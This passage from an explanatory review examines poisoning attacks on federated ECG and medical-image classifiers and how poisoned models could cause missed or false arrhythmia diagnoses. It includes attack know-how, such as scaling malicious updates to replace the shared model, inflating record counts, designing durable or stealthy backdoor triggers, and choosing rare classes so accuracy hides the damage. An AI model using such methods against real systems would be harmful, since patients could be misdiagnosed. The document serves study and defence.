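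Papers define sign flipping differently, and the definition affects how far the shared model moves. *FedGuard* (2025), a paper on defences, has malicious sites invert each parameter of their local updates. Raza and colleagues reverse the sign of the trained parameters and also enlarge them. Suppose the shared parameter stood at 2.00 and honest training would raise it to 2.10. A hospital that reversed its change would return 1.90, while one that reversed the whole parameter would return −2.10. With the same four honest hospitals, the new shared value would be 2.06 in the first case and 1.26 in the second, before any enlargement.

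In a same-value attack, the site replaces every parameter with one constant. A large constant outweighs the honest values and ruins the model in a single round, which anyone who tested it would notice. Additive noise has a less consistent effect because it randomly pushes some parameters up and others down, and these directions tend to change between rounds. With five equal hospitals, averaging also cuts one site's noise to a fifth. *FedGuard* includes a cruder version in which the site discards its training and sends random parameters.

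In gradient ascent, the attacker's program trains the model by adjusting its parameters to increase the error instead of reducing it. After one small step, the result is the same as reversing the sign of an honest change. Over several passes, the two methods give different results. Honest training slows down as the error approaches its minimum, but cross-entropy has no maximum, so ascent can keep making the change larger.

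Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced model poisoning as a separate class of attack, built on enlarged updates. Their attacker trains a complete malicious model, X, and wants it to replace the shared model, G. Sending X as it stands would not work, because averaging would shrink the difference between the two. The attacker therefore divides the difference by the site's weight, w:

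change sent = (X − G) / w

For one of five equal hospitals, w is 0.2, so the attacker multiplies the difference by five, sending −0.50 to move the parameter by −0.10. In the example, the average would be only −0.02 because the honest hospitals push the parameter the other way. Replacement works best when the model has nearly finished training and the honest changes are small. If they had shrunk to a tenth of their size, the same −0.50 would give an average of −0.092.

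Attackers who enlarge their model updates can need far fewer malicious participants than those who only poison training data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight malicious ones to make a backdoor work half the time, compared with 400 for data poisoning. Enlarged updates stand out, though, so attackers may reshape them to get past a filter.

A hospital that overstates its record count does not need to enlarge its poisoned update as much. In the last row of the table, the hospital reports four times its real count, which raises its weight to 50%, so an update of −0.10 exactly cancels the honest hospitals' updates. To bring the average down to −0.10, it needs to send only −0.30, instead of the −0.90 required with an honest count. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this a weight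 attack and notes that the server has no effective way to check the counts because the data are private.

A site can lower the shared model's accuracy just by misreporting how many training examples it has. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025), one site's false count lowered accuracy on everyday photographs by 2.6% under FedAvg and by up to 3.8% under three other training methods. A false count has no effect if the average isn't weighted by dataset size, as in the version of FedAvg used in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) and the plain mean that Georgiades and colleagues used for ECGs.

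### Backdoors and ordinary accuracy

A backdoor adds a hidden rule to the model and can come from poisoned records, a poisoned update or both. The attacker puts a trigger into some of the hospital's ECGs, changes the labels on those ECGs and leaves the rest alone. The trigger might be a small bump in each beat, or a brief ripple that resembles interference from a muscle. In the notation of Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, the attacker then minimizes the sum of two errors:

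Σ L(x, y) + Σ L(x′, y′)

The left term covers ordinary ECGs, x, with their correct labels, y. The right term covers ECGs with the trigger, x′, and the attacker's chosen labels, y′. L is the model's error on one recording. Training can lower both terms at once because the trigger separates the two groups. For example, a ventricular beat is labeled "normal" if it has the bump and "ventricular" otherwise. The model learns to use the bump like any other informative feature, such as a missing P wave. NIST cites work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data.

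Even a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate causes no errors when a hospital tests the model on 10,000 ordinary ECGs, because none of them contains the trigger. The attacker has good reason to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary ECGs. Fenaux and colleagues note that a model that performs badly is unlikely to be used, and the backdoor would then be worthless.

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates the idea on ECGs, both as one-dimensional signals and as two-dimensional images. The attack was meant to make an arrhythmia classifier report "normal" when an arrhythmia recording carried the trigger. It was tested in transfer learning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a new task. The paper therefore shows that an ECG model can hold such a rule, but not that one hospital could plant it through averaging.

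A trigger that always has the same shape and position is relatively easy to find and remove. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) therefore generates a different trigger for each recording, designed to look realistic.

Those triggers are artificial, because someone has to add them to the signal. A semantic trigger is a feature that already occurs in some inputs, such as green cars in the example Fenaux and colleagues give. In an ECG, it could be the spikes from a pacemaker. The model would then misread every pacemaker patient's ECG in the way the attacker chose, without anyone altering the recordings. But pacemaker patients also appear in test data. If they make up 1% of it, the backdoor could lower overall accuracy by up to one percentage point, which is easy to miss unless someone tests that group separately.

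### How long the poison lasts

Honest training can repair label flipping fairly quickly. Once the attacker has gone, the remaining hospitals train the model on correctly labelled records, which corrects some of its mistakes each round. Tolpegin and colleagues tested this on images with 50 sites, five of which took part in each round. When the malicious sites took part only in the first 75 of 200 rounds, the model ended with roughly the same recall as an unpoisoned one, though a few runs took an extra 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

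Poisoning is more serious in the last rounds than in earlier ones. Average recall for the attacked class was 12 points lower on one image collection and 24 points lower on another when the final round included at least one malicious site than when every site in that round was honest. In a federation where all hospitals join every round, an attacker who stays to the end is always in the final round. If the hospitals then freeze the model for clinical use, no later rounds will repair it.

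Backdoors can last longer because honest clients' ECGs rarely contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for honest training to correct, so it weakens only when honest updates happen to change the parameters that carry it. If each honest round removed a tenth of the remaining effect, 12% would be left after 20 rounds, but if each round removed a thousandth, 37% would be left after 1,000.

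Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe how honest updates dilute ordinary backdoors until they fail. NIST reports that most disappear unless the compromised sites keep taking part, but that a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker places it in the parameters the model uses least.

Newer backdoors are more durable. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious sites took part for 400 rounds and then left. Two older backdoors gradually weakened, while the paper's own method, which adjusts the trigger during training, stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds with only honest sites. *STAIN-FL* (2026), on federated surveillance systems, shows that a backdoor's success rate can stop fluctuating while the backdoor still works, so a stable rate does not mean the backdoor has been removed. Both papers propose a new attack, so their authors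 have a strong incentive to present it favorably.

### When the site holds only part of the model

Split federated learning divides the neural network between the site and the server. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla applied it to MIT-BIH beats with five simulated sites and a six-layer network. Each site held the first two or three layers, and the server held the rest. Training goes as follows:

1. The site runs its ECGs through its own layers and sends the server the intermediate results, called activations, together with the labels.
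2. The server runs the activations through the remaining layers, compares the answers with the labels and adjusts its layers.
3. The server returns gradients, which the site uses to adjust its own layers.
4. A second server combines the sites' layers by FedAvg and sends the result back to every site.

In SplitFed learning, an attacker at a hospital never holds the server's layers and so can't reverse, enlarge or replace them directly. Khan and Houmansadr (2022), in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, found that existing model-poisoning attacks reduced accuracy only a fifth as much as in ordinary federated learning. They attribute this to each site controlling fewer parameters.

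Flipping labels can corrupt even the server's layers, which the attacker can't see, because the server trains them on whatever labels arrive. In Zahir-Ismail and Shukla's ECG experiments, every attack did more damage when the sites held three layers than when they held two. They reason that more layers give the attacker more room. This isn't obviously right, because the same false labels reach the server in both cases. They also didn't compare their split model with ordinary federated learning, so their results can't show whether splitting the model makes label flipping more or less harmful.

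The server gets more information about each site in this arrangement because it receives activations and a label for every record. It could count the records or detect that a hospital had stopped reporting ventricular beats. But the patients' diagnoses leave the hospital, which ordinary federated learning avoids.

### Poisoning compared with altering an input

Poisoning takes place during training, whereas a test-time attack, or evasion, alters the input to a trained model without changing the model. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) designed "adversarial beats", small disturbances calculated to make an ECG classifier mislabel a heartbeat, and built a signal generator to inject them into a sensor's readings. The classifier would still label an unaltered ECG as before.

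Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish test-time attacks from backdoors by how each uses the boundaries a model draws between classes. A test-time attack pushes an input across an existing boundary, while a backdoor moves the boundaries during training. A backdoor with an artificial trigger also requires the attacker to alter the input at test time. The researchers consider it strictly weaker because anyone who can alter the input could fool a clean model too. Their argument leaves out the work involved. An attacker has to calculate an adversarial perturbation to suit the model, but can choose a simple trigger in advance and reuse it on many patients' recordings.

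Label flipping and semantic backdoors need no access to the patient's ECG, and they can affect patients at every hospital that installs the model. They are also harder to undo than a test-time attack through a tampered sensor, which ends when the sensor is replaced. Hospitals with a poisoned model have to repair it, go back to an earlier version or train a new one.

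## What has poisoning done to ECG and medical image models in experiments?

Few published studies have poisoned a federated ECG model. *Bant*'s atrial fibrillation experiment with five hospitals and the study by Raza and colleagues did so mainly to test defences. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla measured the damage, using split federated learning with no defence. The evidence on backdoors comes from ECG models trained in one place and from federated models that classify medical images.

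### Flipped labels on heartbeats

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla used 26,490 MIT-BIH beats in five classes: normal, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, atrial premature and ventricular premature. They trained the model on a random half and tested it on the rest. They split the training half equally among five simulated sites, about 2,650 beats each. Without an attack, the model classified 88.87% of the test beats correctly when the sites held two of its six layers, and 88.89% when they held three.

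One or two of the sites then flipped labels. In the untargeted attack, they gave every beat the same label. In the targeted attack, they took the class the model recognized best and relabelled it as the class it recognized second best. The distance-based attack also relabelled one class, but chose the wrong label by comparing the shapes of the beats. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Attack | One malicious site, two layers | Two malicious sites, two layers | One malicious site, three layers | Two malicious sites, three layers |
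|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 86.99% | 33.87% | 75.00% | 26.50% |
| Targeted | 88.23% | 83.19% | 87.42% | 82.62% |
| Distance-based | 87.99% | 76.67% | 79.77% | 75.46% |

The paper calculates "accuracy drop" relative to the accuracy before the attack, so it lists a fall from 88.87% to 33.87%, or 55 percentage points, as 61.89%. Two of the listed drops don't match their accuracies. The listed drop should be 70.19% instead of 71.31% for the fall to 26.50%, and 13.73% instead of 11.48% for the fall to 76.67%.

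With two untargeted attackers, the model scored only 26.50%, even though three of the five sites were honest and about 60% of the labels for each kind of beat were correct. The false labels all named the same class. If the five classes were equally common, 52% of all the training labels would name that class, and the model would tend to predict it for ambiguous beats. A model that gave every beat the same label would score 20% on equally common classes, so the poisoned model may have been giving most beats that one label.

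The same share of attackers did far less harm on another task. When four of ten sites used the untargeted attack on a model that reads handwritten digits, accuracy fell from about 96.5% to 89.86% in one version and 86.06% in the other. The share of malicious sites is therefore a poor predictor of the damage unless the task and the model are also known.

Two attackers in five is a large share. In a small hospital federation, two members would have to collude, or an attacker would have to compromise two, perhaps through a shared supplier. The results for one attacker are more relevant to a lone insider or intruder, and the damage was much milder, with two exceptions. When the sites held three layers, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and the distance-based attack lowered it by 9. With two layers, the same attacks lowered it by 2 points and 1 point. The paper's table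 gives one accuracy for each setting and no range from repeated runs, so some of this difference could be chance.

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla also state that accuracy falls even when 10% of the sites are malicious. Their ECG experiment couldn't have tested this because it had only five sites, so one malicious site was already 20%. Their digit experiment had ten sites and could have tested it, but the table has no 10% result for that experiment.

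Real sites are also rarely equal in size. In *Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings*, Dege and Hoog Antink treated three public ECG collections as three sites, with 4,108, 5,489 and 20,517 recordings. Under FedAvg, one malicious site would have 14% of the weight if it were the smallest and 68% if it were the largest, compared with 20% in the experiment with five equal sites.

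### Damage to a single class

Overall accuracy can understate the harm from the targeted attack, because the attack aims at one class and overall accuracy covers all five. In the table, overall accuracy stayed near 83% even with two attackers. If the attacked class made up a fifth of the test beats and suffered the whole loss, a fall of 5.7 points in overall accuracy, with sites holding two layers, would mean that the share of that class's beats the model recognized fell by 28 percentage points. For the distance-based attack, the same calculation gives 61 points.

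Zahir-Ismail and Shukla also plot precision, recall and F1 for each class, and some of the changes are severe. In the two-layer version, precision for one class fell from 40% to 10%, so nine in ten of the model's predictions of that class were wrong. Even before the attack, six in ten were wrong, although overall accuracy was almost 89%. In the three-layer version, F1 for another class was only 1%.

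The experiment attacked the class the model recognized best, which tends to reduce accuracy noticeably. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would more likely choose a rare class, because overall accuracy would hardly change.

### The same patients in training and test data

The random split of single beats doesn't test the model on new patients, a weakness this study shares with the one by Elmir and colleagues. If the 26,490 beats came from all 47 people in MIT-BIH, each half would contain about 280 beats per person on average. Beats from one person's recording look alike, so the model can score well by learning what each person's beats look like.

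The overlap may also have led the experiment to understate the damage. The five sites received their beats from this mixed pool, so each would hold roughly 56 training beats from an average person. When a malicious site mislabelled a person's beats, the other four would still have correctly labelled beats from the same person. In a real federation, most patients attend only one hospital, so no other site could correct the errors in this way.

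Testing on the same patients used in training could also overstate the damage from poisoning. A model that memorizes false labels for one person's beats will tend to repeat them on that person's other beats, and it might make fewer such errors on new patients. Only a test on new patients could show which effect is larger.

Large ECG collections make it easy to test a model on patients it wasn't trained on. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (2026) used 1,453,937 twelve-lead ECGs from 263,143 patients of the Montreal Heart Institute. The researchers put each patient's ECGs in only one of the training, validation and test sets. MIT-BIH, with 47 people, is too small to do this comfortably in a federated experiment. Setting aside a third of them for testing would leave five sites with about six patients each, and some sites might have hardly any examples of a rare beat.

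### Backdoors in ECG models trained in one place

A limited search found no backdoor experiment on a federated ECG model. This is consistent with *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which describes research on federated backdoors as largely confined to image triggers. However, two studies of centrally trained models show that an ECG classifier can learn a backdoor.

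In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, the attacker tampers with a model that other developers will download and adapt. The attack has three main steps:

1. The attacker looks for neurons inside the network that later training or pruning (deleting little-used parts of the network) is unlikely to disturb.
2. The attacker computes a trigger that strongly activates those neurons.
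3. The attacker adjusts nearby parameters until abnormal beats with the trigger come out as "normal". The attacker doesn't need the original training data for this. Instead, the attacker averages heartbeats from a public dataset, adjusts the result until the model classifies it with confidence, and uses such artificial ECGs to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

On MIT-BIH beats, the backdoor in a model that took the ECG as input in the form of a one-dimensional signal worked on 91.3% of triggered beats from the original data and 98.4% of those from a separate portion. The model still classified 90.8% of ordinary beats correctly, a relative loss of 1.5%. When the researchers converted the beats to images and used an image model, the backdoor worked on 94.7% and 99.8% of triggered beats from the same two sets, but the model classified only 78.2% of ordinary beats correctly.

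One result suggests that the noise in ECGs can help an attacker. The researchers cleaned the inputs with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs a signal and tends to lose details unlike its training data. When the attacker had not designed the trigger to survive cleaning, the attack's success rate fell from 95.4% to zero on photographs of faces, but only from 93.3% to 45.4% on ECGs. The researchers attribute this difference to the natural noise in time series, which may mask the trigger.

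The second study, *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, found simple triggers harder to plant in time series than in images. A heartbeat may be recorded as about a hundred numbers, which leaves less room to hide a pattern than an image's thousands of pixels. The researchers therefore trained a second network to generate a trigger for each recording, and limited each trigger's size to 10% of the signal's range. They alternated between training the generator and the classifier, so that the generator can learn to produce patterns that the classifier learns easily.

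They tested the method on ECG5000 and other datasets, poisoning 10% of the training data. When the attacker could only supply poisoned data and someone else trained the model, the generated triggers worked 84% to 89% of the time, compared with about 55% for simple fixed triggers. However, all 5,000 beats in ECG5000 come from one patient's recording. This is the most extreme case of the patient-overlap problem, so the result can't show whether the triggers would work on anyone else. The method also takes more work after training than a fixed trigger does, because the attacker has to generate a separate trigger for each ECG to be misread.

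Poisoning 10% of a pooled dataset differs from poisoning half the records at one of five hospitals in a federation, even though the overall share of poisoned records can be the same. In the federation, the poisoned hospital trains its own copy of the model, and the server averages it with copies trained on clean data at the other four. The closest available test of this difference used brain scans.

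### Brain scans: one malicious hospital or two

For the master's thesis *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, Coduri (2025) trained models to sort brain MRI scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". The trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the lower right of the image, and the attacker's target label was "no tumour". Coduri first trained on pooled data, then divided the scans among four simulated hospitals, which all took part in 20 rounds of FedAvg. The malicious hospitals poisoned 30%, 60% or 90% of their scans and otherwise trained normally, without enlarging their updates.

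When the training data was pooled, poisoning 10% of the scans created a backdoor that worked on 99.89% of triggered scans in VGG-16, a large model, and 98.90% in MobileNetV2, a smaller one. The attack was much less successful in a federation of four hospitals, even though the one malicious hospital poisoned between 7.5% and 22.5% of all the scans. Coduri calls the success rate there "far from perfect". It rose when the hospital increased the poisoned share of its own scans from 30% to 60%, then fell at 90%, perhaps because such a distorted update conflicted with the honest ones.

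Two malicious hospitals were enough to make the backdoor reliable. When the data was divided evenly among hospitals and two or more were malicious, the backdoor worked about 99% of the time in VGG-16 and at least 92.8% of the time in MobileNetV2. Dividing the data unevenly made little difference. In one run with an uneven split, two of the four hospitals poisoned half their scans, and the backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered scans in VGG-16. The model still classified 90.3% of ordinary scans correctly, compared with 92.2% without an attack.

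The ECG label-flipping results also worsened sharply when the number of attackers rose from one to two. The attackers in both experiments only corrupted records. A single hospital that also enlarged its update might do similar damage alone, but neither experiment tested this.

In Coduri's experiments, both models had already been trained on other images. When the hospitals froze the layers that detect visual features and trained only the final classifier, the models mostly failed to learn the trigger. With 10% of the pooled scans poisoned, the attack's success rate dropped to 9.27% for VGG-16 and 30.68% for MobileNetV2. Poisoning more scans raised the success rate but lowered ordinary accuracy.

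In the extreme case, the attack success rate was 100%, but accuracy on ordinary scans was 30.9%, which is the share of test scans with no tumour. The model had started to classify every scan as "no tumour", with or without the white square. Any hospital that tested such a model would notice that it was useless.

Test scans that show no tumour to begin with can also inflate the success rate, because the attacker's label, "no tumour", is correct for them even without the trigger. In the frozen MobileNetV2 model, Coduri found a success rate of 52.02% with these scans included and 30.68% without them. For ECGs the distortion could be much larger if the attacker's label were "normal", because most beats are normal. If 90% of the test beats were normal and the model classified them correctly, counting them all would give the attack a 90% success rate even if the trigger never worked.

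### Success rates near 100% in medical vision-language models

The highest success rates in the federated medical studies need the same scrutiny. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested models that classify a medical image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Five simulated sites trained on three public image collections. The study compared FedAvg with several alternatives, including FedProx, the variant meant for uneven data. The table gives ranges where the results varied with the strength of the attack:

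| Method and images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.93% |
| FedAvg, kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| FedAvg, organs on CT | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 51–56% |
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–100% |

Under FedAvg, accuracy on ordinary images fell so far that Fime and colleagues' models appear to have collapsed, as Coduri's did in the extreme case. Fime and colleagues instead interpret the 99.93% and 100% results as severe susceptibility to a trigger. The kidney-cell model scored exactly 32.07% at all three attack strengths, and so did the one trained with another method, FedPer, as would be expected if both models gave every image the same label. Such a collapse is more likely because the sites froze the image-reading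 part of the model and trained only the classifier. Coduri found that attackers had to sacrifice accuracy to make a backdoor work in this setup.

The FedProx results are better evidence of a hidden backdoor. On bowel tissue, the trigger worked about half the time and accuracy didn't fall. On kidney cells, the trigger worked almost every time and accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points, although the model was already wrong more than half the time. The paper is mostly about test-time attacks, and its section on the backdoor doesn't describe the trigger or give the number of malicious sites, so it is hard to say how strong an attacker these results require.

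An experiment on skin images shows more clearly that a backdoor can work without ruining the model. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* (2024) hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, meaning its pattern of coarse and fine detail, instead of stamping a visible mark on it. On ISIC-2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time, whether the data was evenly or unevenly distributed. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed above 70% in both cases, as it had been without the attack.

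### From images to heartbeats

The image studies show that averaging with FedAvg doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and the server averages an ECG model's parameters in the same way. Together with the results on centrally trained ECG models, this means a backdoor is probably feasible in federated ECG training, though the success rates from these experiments don't carry over to that setting.

One reason is that a trigger is harder to add to an ECG than to a scan. An attacker can put a white square in the same corner of every scan, but an ECG program usually filters the signal, cuts it into beats and rescales each beat. Filtering might remove a brief ripple. If the program rescales each beat so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1, adding a tall spike would shrink the rest of the beat. The trigger must also work at different heart rates and on differently shaped beats. An attacker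 who changes the digital record after this processing avoids these difficulties but needs access to the hospital's software.

Research on brain signals suggests that an attacker could put a trigger into the signal. In *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng and colleagues (2023) used narrow, regularly repeated pulses that someone could add during recording. A similar approach is plausible for ECG, which also measures small voltages through electrodes on the skin. But the heart's signal is much stronger than the brain's and has its own regular spikes, so the same pulses might not work.

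The protection that Coduri found in frozen layers may not transfer either. It depends on a trusted model that already detects useful features, and developers who train an ECG classifier from scratch don't have one. Phones running Cardio-FL, the Android app described earlier, train the parameters that represent a beat's shape and keep the labelling part fixed, which is the reverse of what protected the brain-scan models.

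### An ECG attack without poisoning

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on ECG Classification in Federated Learning via Adversarial Training*, Çelik and Güllü (2025) altered only the test beats, after training had finished, so their results don't measure the effect of poisoning. Accuracy fell from 98.44% to 7.47%, a larger drop than in any of the label-flipping experiments. They warn in the introduction of malicious participants who manipulate training, but in the experiment all ten sites trained honestly on MIT-BIH beats.

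The experiment used four methods to calculate small changes to ECG beats that would make the model err. Three of them changed each point of a beat by at most 8/255, or about 3%, of the beat's height. The simplest of these lowered accuracy to 73.87%, and the other two, which repeat the calculation in small steps, lowered it to about 35%. The fourth method, which has no such fixed limit, lowered it to 7.47%. Federated learning is relevant mainly because every site receives the model's parameters, which makes the changes easier to calculate.

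In the proposed defence, adversarial training, each site added altered copies of its own beats to the training data. With this defence, accuracy stayed near 95% against the three limited methods and rose to 46.65% against the fourth. On unaltered beats, accuracy fell from 98.44% to 97.60%. Recall averaged over the five classes fell further, from 92.80% to 88.79%, so the decline was mostly in the rarer classes. The beats were split 80/20 at random, with no mention of separating patients, so the accuracies may be too high for new patients.

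Adversarial training teaches a model to give a beat the same label after a small disturbance, but it does not check whether the label was right. In Çelik and Güllü's method, each altered copy keeps the label of the original beat. If a malicious site had marked a ventricular beat "normal", the model would train on that false label with both the original beat and the altered copy.

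## How could a poisoned model cause missed or false arrhythmia diagnoses?

A wrong label harms a patient when someone acts on it, or when it keeps someone from acting. The poisoning experiments only count wrong labels on stored test data. Clinical studies have tracked how wrong computer readings affected treatment, but ordinary software errors caused those readings, not attacks. The link from poisoning to patient harm is therefore an inference from two separate sets of evidence.

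### From the model's output to the patient

The software often drafts a report for a clinician to check. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes AI-HEART, a system that analyses each recording from a portable monitor and adds the case to a worklist with a summary of the main findings. The clinician reviews the trace and the segments the system has highlighted, then confirms, changes or rejects its suggestions before finalizing the report.

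Clinician review catches false findings more easily than missed ones. If the model wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, the clinician sees the label next to the trace that contradicts it. If the model misses an episode, it highlights nothing, and the clinician has to find the episode unaided. That is feasible on a ten-second ECG but not on a two-week recording, which contains about 1.4 million heartbeats.

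An emergency department might also use the output to decide which patient a doctor sees first. According to the interview study *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, a false negative could delay urgent treatment, and a false positive could lead to unnecessary alarm, tests, monitoring or admission. A wearable alert goes to the wearer, who may not call a doctor, and getting no alert may reassure someone who has felt palpitations.

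A bedside monitor sounds its alarm before anyone has checked the reading. If the alarm is false, the nurse who responds can see that the patient is well. But when the monitor misses an arrhythmia, no one is called to check. Monitors usually have a separate alarm for a very fast or slow heart rate, which gives staff a second chance to catch a dangerous rhythm.

A mislabelled beat doesn't always become a missed diagnosis. Single early beats from the ventricles are common and often harmless, whereas ventricular tachycardia is a rapid run of them. Suppose a monitor reports a run whenever the classifier labels three beats in a row "ventricular", and poisoning makes the classifier miss a quarter of such beats. If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss only about 8% of ten-beat runs. But the beats in a run tend to look alike, so the classifier would probably mislabel nearly all or hardly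 any of them, and the share of missed runs could approach a quarter. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla measured the effect of label flipping on single beats, so their results don't show how many runs a monitor would miss.

### What accuracy hides in 10,000 ECGs

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier on 10,000 ECGs, 200 of which show atrial fibrillation. Before poisoning, the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. One attack cuts its sensitivity to 75% and another cuts its specificity to 90%. These numbers are hypothetical.

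| | Before poisoning | Sensitivity cut to 75% | Specificity cut to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 190 | 150 | 190 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 294 | 294 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 96.96% | 96.56% | 90.10% |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 34% | 16% |
| G-mean | 96.0% | 85.3% | 92.5% |

When sensitivity falls to 75%, the classifier misses five times as many cases, but accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points. When specificity falls to 90%, false alarms more than triple and accuracy drops by almost seven points.

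An attacker who relabelled atrial fibrillation as "normal" might raise the model's accuracy. In experiments with photographs, Tolpegin and colleagues found that relabelling one class as another makes a model favour the class named in the false labels. Suppose a classifier read 10,000 ECGs, 200 of which showed atrial fibrillation. If its specificity rose from 97% to 97.5% while its sensitivity fell from 95% to 75%, it would raise 49 fewer false alarms and miss 40 more cases, and its accuracy would rise from 96.96% to 97.05%.

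G-mean shows a fall in sensitivity more clearly than accuracy does, but it doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. It depends on the product of sensitivity and specificity, so swapping the two values doesn't change it. A classifier with 75% sensitivity and 97% specificity misses 50 cases and raises 294 false alarms, while one with 97% sensitivity and 75% specificity misses 6 cases and raises 2,450. Both have a G-mean of 85.3%, so a hospital needs to see sensitivity and specificity separately.

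Staff would also notice the cut in specificity more easily than the cut in sensitivity. The classifier flags 484 ECGs before poisoning and 1,170 after the cut in specificity, so anyone who checks the flagged ECGs would have more than twice as much work. After the cut in sensitivity it flags 444, a drop that staff could easily mistake for chance variation. Of the 9,556 ECGs it then clears, 50 are missed cases, or about one in 191. A cardiologist who reread 100 of the cleared ECGs at random would have a 41% chance of finding at least one missed case, compared with 10% before poisoning.

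### How harmful each error is, and how long it lasts

The usual treatment for atrial fibrillation includes anticoagulants, which reduce the risk of stroke by preventing blood clots but make bleeding more likely. A missed case can therefore leave a patient at higher risk of stroke, while a false diagnosis can lead to treatment that raises the risk of bleeding unnecessarily. A missed ventricular arrhythmia can be more urgent than either.

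| Error | Main harm | When someone is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed ventricular tachycardia | Collapse or death, sometimes within minutes | At once if the patient collapses on a ward; perhaps never if a short episode ends by itself at home |
| Missed atrial fibrillation | Stroke or heart failure that treatment might have prevented | At a later ECG or after a stroke, possibly years later |
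| False atrial fibrillation | Bleeding, side effects of heart-rhythm drugs, unnecessary tests | Within days if a cardiologist reads the ECG; otherwise at a later review, if at all |

Staff can notice a patient's arrhythmia without noticing that the model is faulty. After a collapse, they treat the patient and may have no reason to check how the software labelled an earlier recording. Even if they do check, one missed episode looks like an ordinary error.

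Atrial fibrillation can go unnoticed for much longer because many patients have few symptoms. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (2021) describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for many years after software had read it as a normal rhythm. In one case, the software missed atrial fibrillation on a 71-year-old man's ECG at a local check-up, and he received an appointment for a year later. According to the document, such misses are less common than false findings with conventional software. An attacker could make misses more common than false findings by choosing which labels to flip.

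The evidence on false atrial fibrillation is much better. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the reading. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and heart-rhythm drugs, 90 had unnecessary tests, and 43 were given a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to disprove later because doctors expect a normal ECG between episodes.

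Family doctors corrected fewer of the errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined ECGs from 988 patients at 31 Swedish health centres. In all of them, the software had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm with similar treatment. It was wrong in 89 (9%). The doctor's own interpretation was on file for 77 of these, and in 36 of the 77 (47%) the doctor had accepted the wrong reading. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time.

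Twelve of the Swedish patients started anticoagulants because of the error. None had a recorded major bleed, and five later received the correct diagnosis at a follow-up visit or from the regional anticoagulation service. The other seven may have kept the wrong diagnosis, since diagnoses tend to "stick", as Lindow and colleagues put it. One of the ECGs mislabelled as atrial fibrillation actually showed ventricular tachycardia, so a false diagnosis can also hide a more dangerous arrhythmia.

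The Swedish figures allow a rough estimate of the harm that the extra false alarms in the 10,000-ECG example could cause. If 12 in every 89 false alarms led to anticoagulants, the 294 before poisoning would put about 40 people on the drugs, and the 980 afterwards would put about 132 on them. Lindow and colleagues cite 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year. At that rate, the additional 92 patients would have about three or four major bleeds in a year, some of which would have happened without the drugs.

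Both studies started from ECGs the software had labelled atrial fibrillation or flutter, so neither could count the cases the software missed. Estimating missed cases in a comparable way would require experts to reread ECGs that the software had given neither label.

### Would a doctor catch the error?

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much, a habit called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between users overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and users acting on its incorrect advice. Most ECG experiments test only whether users act on incorrect advice.

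In a randomized trial that Lindow and colleagues summarize, Tsai and colleagues (2003) had hospital residents read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. Seeing the interpretation raised the share of correct readings from 53% to 68% when the computer was right, and lowered it from 57% to 48% when the computer was wrong. Hillson and colleagues (1995) used simulated cases, two of which had a wrong computer reading of the rhythm. Only 24% of the doctors corrected one of these readings, and 10% corrected the other.

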